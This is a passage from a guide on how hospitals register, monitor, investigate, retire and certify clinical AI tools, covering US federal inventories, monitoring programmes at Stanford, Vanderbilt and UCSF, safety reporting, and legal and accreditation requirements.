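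A more serious problem is that the method assumes that being in the registry doesn't affect a tool's chance of turning up in the search. In a hospital this is rarely true. A product with a contract, a login and a project manager is easy to register and easy to find, while a chatbot on a doctor's own phone is likely to be missed by both the registry and the search. Suppose both miss 40 tools on top of the estimated 160. The counts would not change, with 120 tools in the registry, 60 found by the search and 45 on both lists, so the estimate would still be 160. But the true total would be 200, and the registry would cover 60% of it. The estimate is best read as a minimum, and the auditors can't correct it by repeating the same kind of search.

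Errors can also push the estimate up. If five of the 15 "unregistered" tools are actually in the registry under other names, the correct overlap is 50 and the estimate falls to 144. A search that focuses on departments with a reputation for ignoring the rules will also make the registry look less complete than it is.

Auditors can reduce both kinds of bias by choosing some departments at random and looking for every AI tool used in them. They can watch people work, ask which AI tools they used that week and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. This takes longer than exporting purchasing records, but it can uncover tools that no office has on record.

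### Public inventories

US federal agencies must report their AI uses each year, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The 2025 inventories contain 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec. HHS reported the most, with 447, and VA was third. VA's list is the more useful comparison for a hospital because VA treats patients itself. MeriTalk counts 107 health and medicine uses among VA's 159 deployed or piloted ones.

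The VA classes 215 of its entries as high-impact, nearly half of the federal government's 445. C4ISRNET reports that, for those in use, the inventory tracks testing before deployment, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals. Few hospital forms include a question about appeals, but one would be sensible for any tool that affects whether a patient gets an appointment or a service.

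Some entries also report results, which readers should treat with care because they come from the department that runs the tools. VA reports 98.12% accuracy for software that helps fill in forms on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and says the software has assisted with more than 181,000 forms. About 3,400 forms had errors if the accuracy figure refers to whole forms, but the number could be much higher if it refers to individual answers. A hospital that puts accuracy figures in its registry should say what staff counted.

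Auditors have found many gaps in these lists. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it analysed had incomplete or inaccurate data, and that two included uses the agencies later decided were not AI. VA was among the agencies with missing or incorrect entries. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told Congress that VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to fix them. VA has published its 2025 inventory since that testimony and may have corrected them.

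HHS's 2025 AI inventory has no unique identifier for each entry, unlike the previous year's list. FedScoop points out that this makes it hard to tell a new tool from a renamed one. Many fields are blank, and only one entry shows where to find the tool's privacy assessment. Even so, a Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the inventory was among the more detailed that agencies had submitted.

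An organisation can keep a complete inventory of its AI tools without managing their risks. VA had been publishing its inventory for years by January 2026, when its inspector general warned, according to Nextgov/FCW, that the department's health care arm had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The finding was preliminary.

A public list also does little for a patient who has never heard of it. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a Navy veteran, Markus Williams, whose nurse asked whether AI could help with the notes during his appointment. He refused, partly because he didn't really know how the clinic would use it. The nurse's question gave him a choice that a website could not have given him, and a plain description of the tool might have helped him make it.

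Hospitals that want to publish something similar could borrow the format of the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which each public record begins with a short plain-language summary, followed by a separate section of technical details. Some American centres already describe part of what they use. UC Davis Health, in California, has a public web page that gives patients an overview, though it is not a registry. The page mentions predicting which patients are at high risk of sepsis and names Abridge, a tool that helps clinicians write visit summaries.

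A hospital should produce any public list from its internal registry rather than maintain a second list by hand. Separate lists become inconsistent. GovExec (2025) noted that VA's 2024 inventory had 227 uses on the department's own page but 229 in the federal compilation. The hospital should not publish the full registry, because owners will be less frank about a tool's faults if they expect outsiders to read every field. The public version could give each tool's purpose, vendor and status, the patients it affects, and a contact for questions.

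## Tracking a tool after approval

A committee approves a tool because it did well in tests, but the tool's performance can change once staff rely on it. The hospital therefore needs someone responsible for the tool, performance measures with acceptable limits set before launch, and a date for the next review. Staff must also watch for drift, check the vendor's updates, investigate safety events and eventually switch the tool off.

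Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found little of this happening. They interviewed 21 experts, nearly half of them clinical informaticists. Most could describe a model that had failed, but hospitals had nearly always discovered the failure by chance. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewees were all involved in academic research, and some were personal contacts of the research team, so the study can't show how many hospitals neglect monitoring. Still, none described a structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining AI tools, even at large academic centres. A few months later, Keyes and colleagues published the framework that Stanford now uses.

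### Dividing the work between owners and overseers

The owner named in the registry can rarely do all of this alone. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to name the people who will put safeguards in place, read the monitoring results, manage new versions and make the final decision about safety. Some health systems appoint someone from the IT department as technical owner of a product bought from a vendor.

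Hospitals differ on whether the team that deployed a tool or the separate governance team should track it. The deployment team will usually hear about a problem first, but its members want the tool to succeed. The governance team is more detached but knows less about the ward. A sensible division is for the deployment team to collect the results and fix faults, while the governance team sees the same figures and can order a new review without the deployment team's agreement.

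### Measures and thresholds

Staff should write the monitoring plan and the criteria for withdrawal before launch. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists what a plan should contain, including baseline performance, alert thresholds, review dates, the people responsible, and criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the tool.

Technical measures track whether the software runs and its output is right. Measures of use track whether staff read the output and act on it, and outcome measures track whether patients are better off. A tool can do well on one kind and badly on another. IHI describes a readmission model that was reasonably good at ranking patients by risk but wrong about most of the individuals it flagged. If a team gets ten alerts in a week and only one or two of those patients are readmitted, it will soon ignore the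 alerts. A dashboard showing only how well the model ranked patients would not have revealed this problem.

The table gives an invented plan for the sepsis alarm in the registry example.

| Kind of measure | What staff measure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Share of patients who get a score on time | Under 98% on any day | IT checks the data feed that day; nurses use the screening checklist |
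| Technical | Share of alarms that are right | Under 10% for two months running | Owner pauses the alarm and tells the governance team |
| Use by staff | Share of alarms that a nurse answers within 30 minutes | Under 60% in a month | Owner visits the wards to find out why |
| Patient outcome | Time from first signs of sepsis to antibiotics | No better than before launch after six months | Committee decides whether to keep the alarm |

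The second threshold requires two bad months because a single bad month could easily be chance. Suppose the alarm sounds 95 times a month and 14% of its alarms are right. Even if nothing had changed, the share of correct alarms would fall below the 10% threshold about one month in eight, but two such months in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the true share dropped to 5%, both months would almost certainly be under the threshold. However, waiting for the second month means nurses put up with poor alarms for an extra month.

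False warnings add up across a hospital. If staff checked five measures for each of 120 tools every month, they would make 600 checks, and a 5% false-warning rate would give them 30 false warnings to investigate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for formal statistical tests, one for changes in the incoming data and another for a fall in performance. Separate tests are useful because data often change harmlessly. The paper also cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, so hospitals can seldom adopt the vendor's plan.

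A scheduled review makes someone check the tool even if no measure has crossed a threshold. Mount Sinai reviews tools six to nine months after deployment. An informatics chief at another academic centre told Owens and colleagues that the centre had started with checks at least once a year, because about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests that approval for systems that keep learning and that nobody can monitor should expire after a short period unless they pass validation again.

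### Drift and updates

A model can drift when a disease becomes more or less common, when doctors adopt a new treatment guideline, or when the laboratory replaces a machine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the stable performance it had shown in validation. Calibration drifted consistently, often before other changes were detectable.

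Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. A model can become poorly calibrated and still rank patients correctly, for instance if everyone's risk has halved. An alarm set to sound at 20% would then flag people whose real risk was only 10%. Staff can often correct this by rescaling the model's output, which takes much less work than building a new model.

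Retraining needs more caution. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay. It also warns that a tool's overall accuracy may hold steady while it does worse for some ethnic groups. Staff should test a retrained model as a new version. They should also allow for normal variation before concluding that a model has drifted. One informaticist told Owens and colleagues that predictions always drift, with the season and even with the day of the week.

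Some changes come from the hospital itself. The American Medical Association gives the example of a mortality index that feeds into an AI tool. If the inputs to the index change, clinicians see different information and may make different decisions, even though the AI tool itself has not changed.

Vendors' updates are harder to track. A vendor may not report changes even when its contract requires it to, or its tool may use a language model that another company changes. Hospitals therefore need a way to detect unannounced changes.

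For each of its automations, Stanford's team keeps a test set of real patients' records, with the instructions to the model and answers that clinicians have checked. The team reruns the test whenever a language model is updated or withdrawn and uses the results to decide which model to switch to, according to Shah and colleagues' paper on ChatEHR. From time to time, it also extracts some of the same patients' data again and compares the new data with the original data, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff document care.

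A hospital could also run such a test every week, in case the vendor has not announced a change. A query in Stanford's chat window costs 16 cents on average, and at that rate running 50 cases five times each would cost $40. Scoring the 250 answers would cost more, so the hospital would need automated scoring that clinicians had already checked.

### Why monitoring is hard

An alarm that helps staff prevent deterioration can look inaccurate in the records. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and misses 10 others who do deteriorate. Staff respond and prevent deterioration in 20 of the 40. The table shows how accurate the alarm would then appear.

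| | If staff had not acted | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that look right | 40% | 20% |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The more often nurses prevent the harm that the alarm predicts, the less accurate the alarm appears, because the records show no harm to those patients. Retraining the model on these records would also train it to classify the patients the nurses saved as never having been in danger.

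A correct alarm can look false when treatment prevents the event it predicted. To account for this, clinicians can record at the time whether an alarm was justified, as they do for several of Stanford's automations. Results from the silent trial also make a good baseline because nobody acted on the output. Before pausing an alarm for too many false alerts, the owner can read a sample of charts to see whether treatment prevented the predicted events.

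A randomised trial is the clearest way to find out whether a tool works. Vanderbilt University Medical Center is running one on AI advice for preventing blood clots in hospital patients. If the advice works, the group whose clinicians receive it will have a lower rate of clots. But few hospitals could run a trial for every tool, and clinicians may refuse to withhold an alarm they already trust.

Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. A hospital can't fully score a model that predicts one-year mortality until a year after its predictions, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* notes that the true answer is sometimes impossible to obtain. In radiology, someone usually has to read the scans again to establish it. Most radiology monitoring still relies on retrospectively reviewing a small number of hand-labelled cases, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

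Meanwhile, staff can monitor measures that are available immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a platform that researchers tested at two National Health Service sites on radiology tools from outside vendors. The platform tracked the incoming data, the tools' outputs and how often people agreed with them. Each site processed its own data, so patient information did not have to leave the hospital. The test used simulated clinical environments, so it showed that the platform could work but not that it protects patients. Rising agreement is also hard to interpret, because the tool may be improving or radiologists may have stopped checking it.

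A single hospital has too few patients to detect rare harms reliably. Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 20,000 and a hospital uses it for 10,000 patients a year. The hospital has about a 61% chance of seeing no case in a year. Ten such hospitals together would expect five cases a year and have less than a 1% chance of seeing none. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each. Joyce and colleagues say the registry can identify trends sooner than a single organisation could.

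### Monitoring programmes at Stanford, Vanderbilt and UCSF

Stanford groups its measures under system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether it is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). Each monitoring plan also specifies who must act when a measure changes and what they should do.

The ChatEHR paper reports early results from Stanford's seven automations, which ran more than 7,500 jobs with few errors. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's flags. For an automation that looks for infections after surgery, the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of flags, because the team designed it to miss as few infections as possible. Both percentages cover only flagged patients, so they don't measure how many patients the software missed.

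Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as possible hospice candidates, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care. Stanford has no performance figure for the automation that selects patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, because it went live before the team was consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. The team still credits it with millions of dollars in new revenue.

Monitoring the ChatEHR chat window is harder because people can ask it anything. Only about 5% of users rate its answers, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. The team therefore used software to compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had two or more. Yet users gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the patient-history summaries they rated. Some of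 the errors may have been trivial, but a hospital that relied on ratings alone would probably miss many that weren't.

Vanderbilt has built a dashboard called VAMOS to monitor AI across the hospital. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how the dashboard's designers worked with a multidisciplinary team to learn what users needed. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, staff can set limits for accuracy, drift, fairness and how people respond to alerts. If a measure goes outside its limits, they can investigate, warn the teams that use the model, or update or pause it.

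Peter Embi, who leads the work, compares it to monitoring drugs after they go on sale and calls the current system version 1.0. Vanderbilt has made the software open source, and other health systems are joining a network to use it. A hospital with many Hispanic patients might then notice a fault that Vanderbilt, which has fewer, had missed. Embi's account describes what VAMOS can do but doesn't say how many problems it has caught. Gaps like this are common in the field, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that direct evidence on monitoring AI in live use is still limited.

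UCSF has concentrated on choosing what to measure. Its *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel of clinicians, data scientists and other experts rated possible measures for AI scribes from 1 to 9. A measure advanced if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The feasibility threshold keeps the list practical, but it would exclude a measure rated 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility. A hospital that copies the method should record the important measures it excludes and look for ways to make them easier to collect.

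UCSF's programme plans to replace periodic manual checks with continuous automated ones, and to involve a person when results meet set criteria, according to UCSF's *IMPACC News*. People will still have to interpret the results. UCSF reported that a study supported by the programme linked AI scribes to an increase in the work that doctors billed for, but the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had done more work or recorded their work more accurately.

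### Monitoring an agent inside the health record

The fullest account of monitoring a single tool comes from its vendor, Canvas Medical, which also paid for the clinicians' work on the study. Shah and colleagues, a separate group from the ChatEHR team, monitored the company's charting agent, Hyperscribe, in four ways.

| Monitoring | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against criteria | Two clinicians wrote criteria for each of 823 cases, and software scored the notes | Median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions |
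| Clinicians' comments | Users commented during or after real visits | 107 comments in about three months |
| Technical performance | Logs recorded processing times and errors | Median of 8.1 seconds per audio segment |
| Cost | Staff tracked computing charges and clinicians' hours | About $25,000 and 919 hours |

The developers used the results to decide what to change, then ran each new version on all 823 cases before releasing it. To make sure the scores reflected clinicians' preferences, they accepted a clinician's criteria only if that clinician's favourite note always scored higher than their least favourite.

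The most common complaint, in 42 of the 107 comments, was that Hyperscribe did not produce proper chart entries. Treatment plans were often too short. The engineers reorganised how the software detects instructions and let users specify the structure they wanted. Eight comments were about statements attributed to the wrong speaker, such as the father's psychiatric problems recorded in his daughter's history. The engineers traced this to vague instructions at one stage of processing, rewrote them to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to speech recognition software better at telling speakers apart. Only two more such comments followed.

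Another 22 comments were about controlling the session. One clinician couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, so the engineers redesigned the buttons. Scoring notes against criteria would not have revealed this fault, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of monitoring.

In the experiments' logs, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error. Automatic retries fixed 94.2% of the errors, so 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. A hospital should ask its vendors for both the error rate and the eventual success rate, because a rising error rate can reveal a failing component while the success rate is still high.

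Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process works. The fixes probably helped, but the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and all the comments came from early adopters. Users who gave up on the product would also have stopped complaining. The largest rise in scores came with new underlying models, which a vendor could have installed without this monitoring.

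A list of possible investigation outcomes includes a more worrying example, in which one patient's data had contaminated another's and the root cause was unclear. This fault could matter more than all the complaints about short treatment plans, yet it would barely change a percentage. Hospitals should follow up the most serious reports individually, whatever the trend.

Few hospitals could spare 919 hours of clinicians' time, but a smaller version is feasible. Reviewing a case and writing its criteria took a median of 18 minutes, so two clinicians could each cover 50 cases in 15 hours. They would need to take particular care with treatment plans, which the study's clinicians found hardest to turn into criteria.

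### Investigating safety events

Measures and test sets won't catch everything, so hospitals also depend on people to report safety events, which are acts, omissions or failures that harmed a patient or could have. In a March 2026 paper for Duke-Margolis, Joyce and colleagues explain why existing reporting systems often miss AI's role in these events.

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely know when AI tools are used in their care. A woman who finds somebody else's drug history in her notes will probably assume that the doctor made a mistake. Staff may not know either, because an AI score can look like any other number in the chart. Those who do know may trust the tool too much to suspect it, or may blame a colleague. Tools are also updated frequently, so the version that caused the harm may be gone when the investigation starts.

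ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't show how often AI harms patients, because it counts respondents and not uses of AI. But since about a third of respondents were unsure whether they had seen an error, the reports they receive are likely to be incomplete.

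Duke Health has added an AI flag to the system that staff already use to report safety events. Someone who reports a wrong dose, for example, can mark that an AI tool was involved without filling in a second form. An investigation then goes through these steps:

1. An AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the hospital's usual safety review, along with the tool's clinical and model owners.
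2. Together they look for the root cause and ways to prevent a repeat.
3. The clinical reviewer records the severity, the cause, the remedy and any harm that could have happened.
4. The owners carry out the remedy, and staff escalate severe events to AI governance leaders.

Separating governance from deployment matters most when an approved tool is involved in an error. The tool's owners know how it works, but they have a reason to blame the user or the patient's unusual condition. A reviewer from outside the deployment team can ask why the tool let an ordinary user make the mistake.

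Duke keeps a separate list for concerns that aren't safety events, such as a confusing screen or signs of unfairness. Its dashboards adjust event counts for how much staff use each tool, because ten events in 50,000 uses are less alarming than four in 2,000. A rise in reports may be a good sign if it means staff have learned to use the reporting flag.

The flag works only when the person reporting knows or suspects that AI was involved. A hospital can estimate how many events it misses by having a reviewer check a random sample of unflagged reports against the registry. If staff file 12,000 unflagged reports a year and AI played a part in three of 100 sampled, the best estimate is 360 missed events a year. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 1,000, but even 75 would justify better training.

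Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, based the paper on a workshop and discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. The paper usefully describes how reporting can work, but it gives no before-and-after figures to show that the flag increased the number of AI events found. Investigators at any hospital will also need records of the version in use, the input data and the exact output, which the flag doesn't supply. Hospitals should arrange with vendors to keep these records, because a generative model may not produce the same answer again.

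In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, ECRI can warn manufacturers, regulators and other hospitals. This makes the network most useful for faults that each hospital sees only once. Reporting to ECRI does not replace any report that the law requires.

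### Pausing and retiring a tool

When an investigation points to a continuing danger, someone has to be able to stop the tool immediately, even at night. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is needed and have the means to take it. In a hospital, one person often has the understanding and another has the means. A night nurse may see that an alarm is wrong but be unable to turn it off, and the on-call IT analyst who can may not know about the problem.

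One workable rule lets the senior clinician on duty order a pause and requires the analyst on call to carry it out without waiting for the owner or a committee. Turning the tool back on should take longer and require the governance team's agreement. Wrongly pausing a tool for one night usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, if staff have something to use instead. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow in advance. Staff also need to practise it, because nurses who have relied on an alarm for two years may be slow with a paper checklist.

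A hospital can pause a tool without retiring it. The Digital Medicine Society describes an escalation from pausing a tool to recalibrating it and then retiring it. A tool that works well can still become unnecessary, as UW Health's crowding forecast did when the call-in shift it served disappeared. A hospital may also retire a tool because a better one has replaced it, the vendor has withdrawn the model it runs on, or no one is willing to own it.

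Many tools stay switched on long after they stop being useful. Owens and colleagues blame incentives that reward new technology over maintenance, and a fear of being left behind. They also argue that hospitals may prefer not to know about failures, since they are not always liable for harms they never detected. Interviews with 21 people can't establish that motive, and there is a more ordinary explanation. A tool bundled into a larger licence seems to cost nothing, while retiring it means holding meetings, retraining staff and dealing with objections from the few people who like it.

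The review date can counter this if the owner has to justify keeping the tool. For a low-risk tool, the hospital could switch it off for two weeks and see whether anyone complains. Before removing a tool for good, staff should check whether any other software uses its output, since a retired risk score might still be feeding a bed-planning report. They should also tell users what to do instead, end the vendor's access to patient data, and keep the logs in case someone has to investigate an old injury.

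## Meeting legal and accreditation requirements

Few American laws set out how a hospital should review AI tools, but outside requirements affect several steps of the process. In 2026 the federal government kept a rule that makes hospitals look for discrimination in their decision tools, and it repealed one that made software vendors describe how such tools work. Private organisations have also begun to certify hospitals' AI governance, but applying is voluntary.

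### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which in practice includes academic medical centres. In 2024 the federal health department, HHS, applied the ban to patient care decision support tools. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology.

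The duty also covers non-automated tools, such as a flowchart for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would cover a formula for kidney function that adjusts for race, as a widely used one did until 2021. Duke Health already registers rules that clinicians write themselves, but a hospital that registers only AI will need another way to find such tools.

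The registry's inputs field makes the search easier because staff can look up every tool that uses age or sex. But most clinical models use at least one of them, often for good reason. Age predicts many diseases, so removing it could make a model less accurate for everyone.

Searching the inputs also misses some unfair tools. A model that uses only home address and past attendance could still give worse appointments to patients of one race. Hospitals should therefore compare results between groups for every high-tier tool, whatever its inputs.

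In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, lists the void provisions. The list does not include the provision on decision support tools, which remains in force along with the rest of the rule. HHS also said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability.

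It is less clear whether HHS will investigate hospitals over their AI tools. In 2025 the American College of Radiology pointed to changing priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of several online compliance resources. A hospital should still keep a dated record of which tools it identified and what it did about each one, because "reasonable efforts" are hard to prove from memory and a later administration may be more likely to investigate.

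### What vendors no longer have to disclose

Hospitals often depend on the vendor to tell them what goes into a tool. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

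Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, finalised the change on 26 October in the HTI-5 rule. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). But it went ahead with its plan to drop the AI disclosures, often called model cards.

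ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, who have little time to read about training data during a shift. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy, review and monitor tools. The argument about the non-discrimination rule is weaker still. The rule applies to hospitals but not to most software vendors, and a hospital can't tell whether a tool uses race or age if the vendor won't list the inputs.

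Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in purchase agreements, and again with every model update. Vendors have already collected this information for existing tools, so they can't easily argue that collecting it would take months. A hospital with little bargaining power could ask for a shorter list, such as the inputs, the intended patients, results by patient group, known limits and notice of updates. Hospitals always needed such terms for products sold separately from a certified health record, because the federal requirement never covered those products.

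Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often people overrule a tool, and gives an example from Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so clinicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been hard cases that the AI was right to leave to a person, but the figures still show how much human review mattered. They are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

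### State laws and rules in Europe

Some states regulate what hospitals tell patients about AI. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how the patient can reach a person. A message needs no label if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. A hospital can handle both states' rules by adding a question about patient notices to its intake form, so the wording is ready before a tool goes live.

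President Trump has issued an executive order that aims to replace state AI laws with a national framework, Fierce Healthcare reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so hospitals should keep complying with state laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

The European Union's AI Act places more duties directly on hospitals. The Act classes emergency triage software and many AI medical devices as high-risk. A hospital that uses a high-risk tool must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using some of these tools, including triage software, a public hospital must also assess their effect on fundamental rights.

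The Act originally set a deadline of August 2026 for tools such as emergency triage software and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals planning around the original dates should check which deadlines now apply.

In England, hospitals that introduce health software must follow a national clinical safety standard, under which a qualified clinician oversees a log of hazards and a written safety case. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England applies this standard to AI scribes and also tells hospitals to assess the risks to patients' data. American hospitals do much the same work when they review a scribe, but federal law doesn't require a clinician to oversee that work.

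### The Joint Commission's guidance

In the United States, much of the pressure for common standards now comes from private organisations. The largest is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes. Many hospitals use its accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions, so they have reason to follow its advice on AI.

The Joint Commission partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in June 2025. According to Joint Commission (2025), the two would be the first to issue AI guidance for over 80% of US health care organisations and programmes. That figure counts the organisations the guidance could reach, whether or not they follow it.

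Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, released that September, has seven elements. The table matches each one to the step where a hospital would normally deal with it.

| Element | What the hospital should have | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | A person with technical expertise in charge; regular reports to the governing board | Review |
| Privacy and transparency | A way to tell patients about AI that directly affects their care, with consent where relevant | Review and launch |
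| Data security and use | Encryption and access controls; contracts that limit how vendors use data | Purchasing |
| Quality monitoring | Checks that match the risk, with named people responsible | Tracking |
| Safety reporting | Confidential reports of AI-related events to an independent organisation | Tracking |
| Risk and bias assessment | The vendor's account of known risks; tests for bias before and after launch | Triage and review |
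| Education and training | Training for each role; easy access to information about the tool | Launch |

The guidance covers billing, coding and prior authorisation as well as clinical tools, a wider scope than that of UW Health's committee. Reporting to the governing board usefully adds to a committee's usual work, because the board can approve money for monitoring when the committee can't. The guidance also recommends CHAI's Applied Model Card for collecting facts from vendors. If many hospitals ask for the same card, it could replace part of what the federal rule provided.

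The guidance leaves most details to the hospital. Staff should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, but the guidance sets no interval, sample size or minimum performance. Hospitals of very different sizes can therefore use it, but a hospital could also check its sepsis alarm once a year and reasonably say it was following the guidance.

CHAI's governance playbooks, released in May 2026, give more practical help. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight subjects: policy, organisational structure, resources, the AI life cycle, risk and impact assessment, data management, third parties, and education and feedback. More than 100 health care organisations, including academic centres and community health centres, helped develop the playbooks.

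### How the certification works

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit can also apply, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

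The Joint Commission certifies organisations, not AI products, so a vendor cannot use a customer's certificate as evidence that its software is accurate. A committee at another hospital should not accept the certificate as a substitute for local validation.

The first organisation to earn the certification was Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, which announced it in July 2026. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The Joint Commission's reviewers use "tracers", a method they also use in ordinary hospital surveys:

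1. The reviewer picks an AI tool from the hospital's inventory.
2. The hospital produces everything it has on the tool, including the vendor contract, the data it used for evaluation, its risk assessment and its steps for introducing the tool.
3. The reviewer asks users whether they know about the tool, how they use it and whether it helps.

At Hackensack Meridian, the reviewer chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the network's biggest corporate partners. An emergency nurse told the review team that staff treated the tool's output as one more piece of information, like a white cell count.

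Following one tool from contract to bedside is a good test because a hospital can't pass it with a well-written policy alone. The test also makes a registry practically essential, even though it is not one of the seven elements in the 2025 guidance. However, the reviewer can only pick tools that are in the registry. A hospital with 120 registered tools and 40 unregistered ones could do well even though a quarter of its tools went unreviewed.

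Running more tracers also raises the chance of picking an unmonitored tool. If 12 of the 120 registered tools have never been monitored, a reviewer who picks one tool at random has a 10% chance of picking an unmonitored one, and a reviewer who picks five has about a 42% chance of including at least one. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing high-risk tools or those with the thinnest records.

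It is unclear how many organisations have followed Hackensack Meridian. News reports of the launch don't include how long a certificate lasts or what it costs. Applicants should ask about both, since a hospital may replace many of its AI tools between reviews.

### The radiology programme and its competitors

The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2 December 2026). The college's leaders had argued for the programme on the grounds that AI products can perform differently in real use than in tests before sale (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*).

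The new programme builds on ARCH-AI, which the college started in 2024. The requirements for ARCH-AI recognition include an interdisciplinary governance group and an inventory of the facility's algorithms, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities*. Facilities attest to their own compliance. In 2026 the college's council also approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for facilities to follow.

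An academic centre could therefore face one review of its radiology department and another of the whole organisation. The department should take its inventory from the hospital's registry so that the two reviewers don't receive different lists.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks compliance | Progress by December 2026 |
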